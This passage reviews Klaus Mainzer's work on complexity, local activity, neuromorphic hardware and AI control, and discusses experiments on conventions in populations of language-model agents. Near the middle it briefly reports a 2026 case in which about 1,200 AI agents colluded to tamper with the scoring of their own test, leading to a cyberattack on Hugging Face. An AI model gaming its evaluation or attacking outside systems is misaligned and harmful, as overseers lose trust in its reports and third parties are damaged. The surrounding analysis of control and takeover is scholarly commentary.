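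A simple example shows why delay matters. Suppose an operator tries to reduce an error of 1 to 0 by always correcting for the full error. With current information, this takes one step. If each correction instead responds to the error one step earlier, the error cycles endlessly through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1. It never settles at zero, even though the operator means well and the rule is predictable.

Mainzer calls a separate world of robots that enslaves human culture a "horrifying vision" and says that it may be the ultimate consequence of many uncomfortable scenarios, but he does not explain how it would come about. He is more definite about artificial evolution, writing that in the long run it becomes an ethical question whether we want an open-ended evolution that we cannot forecast. In the genetic algorithm above, the programmer chose the measure of fitness and can stop at 111111. Open-ended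 evolution has no such goal, so the most important choice is whether to start it.

Having a choice shows that unpredictability is not the same as loss of control. Even when the logistic map is chaotic, the population always stays between 0 and 1, and anyone who can lower the growth rate far enough can make it settle down. Engineers cannot stop the weather, but they can build dykes without knowing when a flood will come. Conversely, astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it.

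People may lose control of a system because it has no single off switch, because they depend on it too much to turn it off, or because it works against attempts to stop it. Mainzer's observation that people hand over control functions to machines is therefore a better reason for concern than his appeal to nonlinearity. Unpredictability makes the problem worse mainly when a system acts faster than the people supervising it, or when nobody knows which limits to set.

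### An experiment with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied a small system of this kind in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each population consisted of 24 agents running on the same language model. Two randomly selected agents at a time each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

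The groups nevertheless agreed. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference at the start. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. An agent running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, but about 56 per cent of the time by its third. After two mismatches in which it had played M and then Q, it went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after playing Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Repeated interaction amplified this difference. Testing single agents without any history would have missed the bias, so the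 result supports Mainzer's claim that a network can behave differently from its parts.

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. To overturn the convention, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. But groups running on Llama 3.1 switched from the weaker letter to the stronger one without any such agents.

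Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognized the game from their training data and acted out the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked the models whom they thought they were playing against, and every answer was a single opponent. Knowing the game would not tell an agent which letter will win either, and if every agent stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. These points answer the objection well for the group's choice of letter, but the models' readiness to copy a partner after a mismatch may still come from training.

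Later work gives less support to the claim that nobody can forecast such systems. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible recent history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes. Larger groups were more predictable. When agents running on GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", the share of runs in which the group settled on "African" rose from 63 to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large groups never settled on either word.

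The language models' slight bias acts like the weak external field that determines the direction in which a cooling magnet becomes magnetized. The final state is then easier to predict than the next exchange, unlike the weather, which is easier to predict in the short term.

How agents are connected can also affect which convention they adopt and how easily it is overturned. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents, some of which could interact only with fixed neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs whatever the network. In one of the two exceptions, populations of 10,000 always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could interact, but chose "he" in 95 per cent of runs when each agent had four fixed neighbours.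 On the most uneven network, committed agents typically had to make up 3 per cent of the population to overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, and 35 per cent if they held the least connected ones.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) used measurements of single agents to successfully predict how far political posts would spread among 1,000 agents. They had to measure each agent's response in context, because forecasts that ignored the number of contacts were wrong. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 20 and 94 per cent, depending on the post.

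These agents had only two options in each interaction, and agents with more freedom are harder to test in advance. Passaro and colleagues mention a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of their own test. This led to a successful cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face. No existing forecast of word choices would have covered such behaviour. But where operators can measure how a group will behave before they release it, collective effects are a weaker excuse than Mainzer's essay allows, and the operators are responsible for the group as well as for each agent in it.

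## What the later books on artificial intelligence kept and changed

Mainzer returned to the brain in *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: When Do Machines Take Over?"), an introduction to AI that Springer published in 2016, with new editions in 2019 and 2026. In the 2019 edition, the chapter *Neuronale Netze simulieren Gehirne* ("Neural Networks Simulate Brains") cites *Gehirn, Computer, Komplexität* as its first reference, in support of its opening statement that brains are complex information systems.

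Much of the material is the same. The chapter cites Hebb, McCulloch and Pitts, and Hopfield, and in the 2016 edition it runs from cognition through learning algorithms to emotions and consciousness. Its title is more confident than the tenth chapter of the 1997 book, where Mainzer asked whether neural networks could simulate the brain's systems. But in the abstract he still asks which synaptic processes underlie perception, thought and language, so his earlier question remains open.

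### The brain as one solution among many

The larger change is in the role of the brain, which in 1997 was the model for a new kind of computer. Mainzer (2016), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, proposes a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on brains or human beings: a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on how independent it is, how complex the problem is and how efficient its method is. By this definition, organisms, cars, factories and power grids can all be intelligent to some degree without being conscious.

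Mainzer compares AI with flight. Engineers achieved flight once they understood aerodynamics, and then built jet aircraft, which work differently from anything in nature. In the same way, a programmer may find a better solution than evolution did.

With this definition, we don't have to settle whether machines could be conscious before asking whether they could take over. But it doesn't provide a single scale, because Mainzer gives no rule for comparing a slow system that needs no help with a fast one that needs constant supervision.

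### Why some media form patterns

Mainzer's main addition to the theory of self-organization came from his work with the electrical engineer Leon Chua. *Local activity principle* (Mainzer and Chua, 2013) argues that patterns form in a uniform medium because its elements can amplify small signals.

In a grid of identical cells that all start in the same state, each cell changes according to its own chemistry or electronics and exchanges matter or energy with its neighbours by diffusion. Diffusion evens out differences, so it is not obvious why spots or waves should appear. Earlier theorists held that such patterns require nonlinearity and a supply of energy. Mainzer (2026), in *Self-organisation of complex dynamical systems*, considers this condition too crude, because a circuit of batteries and nonlinear elements forms no patterns if none of the elements is locally active.

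To test a cell, start with it at rest and apply a tiny input i(t), such as a current. If v(t) is the response, such as a change in voltage, the energy that has entered the cell by time T is

w = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) · i(t) dt

The cell is locally active if some input makes w negative at some time T, which means more energy has flowed out than in. The difference has to come from an outside source, such as a battery for a transistor or glucose for a nerve cell.

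The simplest cell obeys dv/dt = λv + i. Solving this for i and putting the result into the integral gives

w = ½v(T)² − λ ∫₀ᵀ v(t)² dt

If λ is negative or zero, w can't be negative, so the cell is passive. If λ is positive, an input that raises v and brings it back to zero leaves only the second term, so w is negative. For example, if λ = 1 and v = sin(πt) from t = 0 to t = 1, then w = −½. If λ = −1, the same v gives w = +½.

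A cell this simple is locally active only when it is also unstable. Cells with two or more variables can be locally active and still return to rest when left alone, a condition that Chua and Mainzer call the edge of chaos. Garay, Siegmund and colleagues (2016), in *A remark on local activity and passivity*, give an example that shows how such a system can become unstable:

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −2y

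Left alone, y dies away and x follows. Now add a damping term that reduces the difference between x and y:

dx/dt = −2x + 11y

dy/dt = x − 3y

If x starts at 1 and y at 0.26, both now more than double in each unit of time. Before the change, y strongly affected x, but x had no effect on y. The damping term lets x affect y too, creating a feedback loop. Garay and colleagues also discuss FitzHugh–Nagumo, a simplified model of a nerve cell. With their parameter values, its resting state becomes unstable when the damping coefficient rises above about 0.05, so more damping can start an oscillation.

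The local activity principle adds a test of single parts to the earlier discussion of self-organization. In the fluid experiment, physicists look for whole-system patterns that grow at a threshold. The local activity test examines one cell in isolation and finds conditions under which no pattern can form, however the cells are coupled by diffusion. Mainzer applies it to the Brusselator, a model of self-organizing chemical reactions with two adjustable parameters. Each pair of values makes the cell passive, active and unstable, or active and stable. Earlier work had found the boundary of instability but neglected the small active and stable region, where Mainzer thinks complex patterns are most likely.

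This improves on the magnet analogy for nerve cells, since researchers can measure voltages and currents. *On Local Activity and Edge of Chaos in a NaMLab Memristor* (Ascoli, Demirkol and colleagues, 2021) applies the same theory to a real electronic component.

Mainzer goes too far when he calls local activity the origin of complexity. The proof shows that passive cells settle into one uniform state, so local activity is necessary for patterns in these systems, but it is not sufficient. Garay and colleagues point out that a system at the edge of chaos need not show complexity, and that nobody fully understands how local activity might produce it. Mainzer and Chua also extend the principle to financial markets and the early universe, where it is much less clear what should count as the input, the response and the energy.

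Mainzer also became bolder about consciousness, which the 1998 essay had treated as a speculative application. In 2026, discussing how consciousness emerges, he writes that local activity and the theory of order parameters provide mathematically rigorous explanations. But the mathematics only shows when a uniform grid of cells can develop a pattern, so it doesn't help explain how brain activity is related to experience.

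### Control through design

According to TUM, Mainzer argued in *Leben als Maschine?* ("Life as a Machine?", 2010) that technical systems must become more autonomous to cope with the complexity of human life. Greater autonomy creates problems of control, ethics and law. His answer was to develop complex systems, from new microorganisms to thinking robots, as servants of human beings.

The 2016 book extends this into a call for *Technikgestaltung*, the deliberate shaping of technology. Mainzer wants people to decide what purpose AI should serve before they develop it further, and his ethical standard for AI is its value as a service to society. He also argues that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics, and calls for basic research so that algorithms stay under control.

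A superintelligence would obey these laws, but that is not very reassuring, because something can obey the laws of physics and still be dangerous, as a hurricane does. The limits of logic also apply to the people supervising it. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, so none can decide for every program whether it will ever do a particular harmful thing. Supervisors can avoid this problem only by restricting themselves to programs simple enough to check.

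By 2019, Mainzer was more worried about neural networks whose inner workings nobody could see. The second edition called for testing and verifying AI programs so that they could be certified. Mainzer (2025), in *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), explains that testing reveals only the errors that testers happen to find, whereas formal verification would prove that certain errors cannot occur. A network with just 60 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 36 years to test at a billion a second. But one line of arithmetic proves that a unit with weights of 2 and −1, and inputs between 0 and 1, never produces a sum above 2.

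Verification requires an exact statement of what the system should do. Engineers can prove that a car will brake whenever its computer detects a pedestrian. Proving that the computer will detect every pedestrian is much harder, because nobody has defined exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

The later books are more optimistic about what design can achieve, but they don't refute the 1998 view that nobody can control large networks in the long run. The experiments with groups of language models show that certifying a program does not certify the network it joins. The emphasis on choice was not entirely new, since Mainzer had already treated the decision to start an open-ended evolution as an ethical one, but he now asked engineers for specific safeguards.

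### Rules joined to learning

The demand for verification is also one reason for hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit rules. Mainzer and Kahle (2022), in *Grenzen der KI*, a separate book with the same main title as the 2025 chapter, develop the case for it. (The co-author is Reinhard Kahle, as the title page confirms, although TUM's list calls him Richard.)

One of their examples is a small program for flight connections. Its facts are that there are direct flights from Lisbon to Frankfurt and from Frankfurt to Stuttgart. Its rules state that a city is reachable if there is a direct flight to it or to another city from which it is reachable. When asked whether Stuttgart is reachable from Lisbon, the program returns yes, and anyone can check each step. In driving, by contrast, an instructor can teach the first lessons as rules, but after that the learner needs practice.

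A hybrid system could use a neural network to read a photographed timetable, then apply rules like these to find the connections. The rules would make the deduction reliable but would not correct the network's mistakes. If the network read 99 per cent of entries correctly and its errors were independent, it would read both flights in a two-flight connection correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

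Mainzer and Kahle are cautious about declaring limits to AI. They recall that neural networks later overcame many of the limits that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described in his 1972 book on what computers could not do. They doubt that AI could ever find mathematical solutions as human mathematicians do, but don't rule it out in principle.

Mainzer was less cautious in the 2025 chapter, where he wrote that ChatGPT could not do the simplest mathematics and only imitated computer programs by guessing. This is no longer true of language models, which now write large programs and prove difficult theorems. The case for hybrid AI therefore can't rest on the claim that learning systems can't reason. Mainzer's proposal to combine machine learning with proof assistants (programs that check every step of a proof) has held up better. Mathematicians now use proof assistants to check proofs written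 by AI.

### Hardware modelled on the brain

Mainzer and Kahle's outlook on hybrid AI also includes neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware built to work like networks of nerve cells. Here the brain becomes a model again, mainly because it uses so little energy. It runs on about 20 watts, according to VDE dialog (2025). Mainzer's *Neuromorphe Computer und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) contrasts this with supercomputers that can use as much energy as a small town.

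Part of the difference arises because ordinary computers keep memory and processor apart and have to move data between them. Mainzer's preferred alternative is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through it. In Hewlett-Packard's version, a voltage moves gaps in the oxygen structure of a thin layer of titanium dioxide, which changes its resistance. The gaps stay in place when the voltage is off, so the component can store the strength of a connection without power.

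Memristors can also calculate with the connection strengths they store. Suppose two memristors have conductances of 2 and 3 millisiemens and receive 0.1 and 0.2 volts. They pass currents of 0.2 and 0.6 milliamperes, which add up to 0.8 milliamperes in a shared wire. This total is the weighted sum used in a model neuron, and the memristors calculate it where the weights are stored.

Mainzer compares synapses to passive memristors of this kind, and the channels that produce nerve pulses to locally active ones. He suggests that if brains consist of memristors, electronic circuits may someday emulate human minds. The memristor gives the 1998 argument a specific electronic component, but the argument still assumes substrate independence, since a memristor leaves out the chemistry of a synapse.

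The energy argument is plausible, especially for small devices. According to VDE dialog, battery-powered sensors with neuromorphic chips could run for months or years instead of hours or days. But we can't work out how much energy a neuromorphic chip would save by comparing a brain with a supercomputer, because the two do different work. Engineers have to measure how much energy neuromorphic and conventional chips use for the same task, including any conversion between analogue and digital signals.

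### Computing beyond the Turing limit

In the 2025 chapter, Mainzer makes the bolder claim that brain-like analogue computers could solve problems that no Turing machine can. If human brains had this ability, that would explain why no program could imitate the mind. The 1998 essay gave no such explanation.

The argument depends on the numbers that a neural network uses as weights. With whole-number weights, a simple network can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether brackets match at every possible depth. Recurrent networks, in which signals can travel in loops, can do everything a Turing machine can if their weights are fractions, and more if their weights are arbitrary real numbers.

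The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. A weight between 0 and 1 could have an nth binary digit that is 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it does not. A network could read the digits by repeated doubling. For example, if the weight is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625, doubling it gives 1.25, so the first digit is 1. Removing the 1 and doubling again gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Another doubling gives 1, so the third digit is 1. If its weight encoded which programs halt, the network could decide whether any given program halts.

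Noise is the main objection. A voltage accurate to one part in a thousand fixes only about ten binary digits, and reading the hundredth would require an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁰. Each doubling also doubles the error, as in the chaotic logistic map. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even tiny amounts of typical analogue noise reduce such networks to the computing power of finite automata. Even without noise, setting the weight correctly would require already knowing which programs halt or having a physical process that produces exactly the right number.

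Mainzer also cites Alfred Tarski's proof that there is a decision procedure for statements about real numbers, whereas Gödel had shown that no such procedure exists for whole numbers. But Tarski's procedure covers only statements built from addition, multiplication and comparison. An ordinary computer can carry it out, so the proof doesn't show that analogue hardware can go beyond the Turing limit.

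Mainzer is right that many practical problems involve continuous quantities, such as reconstructing an image of an organ from scanner measurements. Analogue hardware may solve some of them faster or with less energy, and it could be worth building for that reason alone, though he acknowledges that digital approximations are often good enough. Since real brains are noisy, the theory of ideal analogue networks gives little reason to think that brains can compute more than a Turing machine.

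### When do machines take over?

In 2016, Mainzer rejected the idea of waiting for a "singularity", a predicted moment when AI replaces human beings, and asked what people should use AI for. He also wrote that AI had long dominated everyday life without many people noticing. In this sense, machines were already taking over particular tasks, much as the 1998 essay had described people handing control functions to computer networks. Defining intelligence as independent and efficient problem-solving does not answer the separate question of whether machines could take power against human wishes.

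The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2026 (Mainzer, 2026). Its public summary and chapter list do not say whether or when machines will take over, and the last chapter is still called "From Natural through Artificial to Superintelligence?". The book is described as showing that AI is more than statistical data optimization and is beginning to explain and make decisions. This is a marked change from Mainzer's 2025 chapter, which called ChatGPT nothing but a stochastic machine. The summary still ends by demanding that people shape AI so that it serves them. If machines are beginning to make decisions themselves, that demand is more urgent than in 2016 and probably harder to meet.
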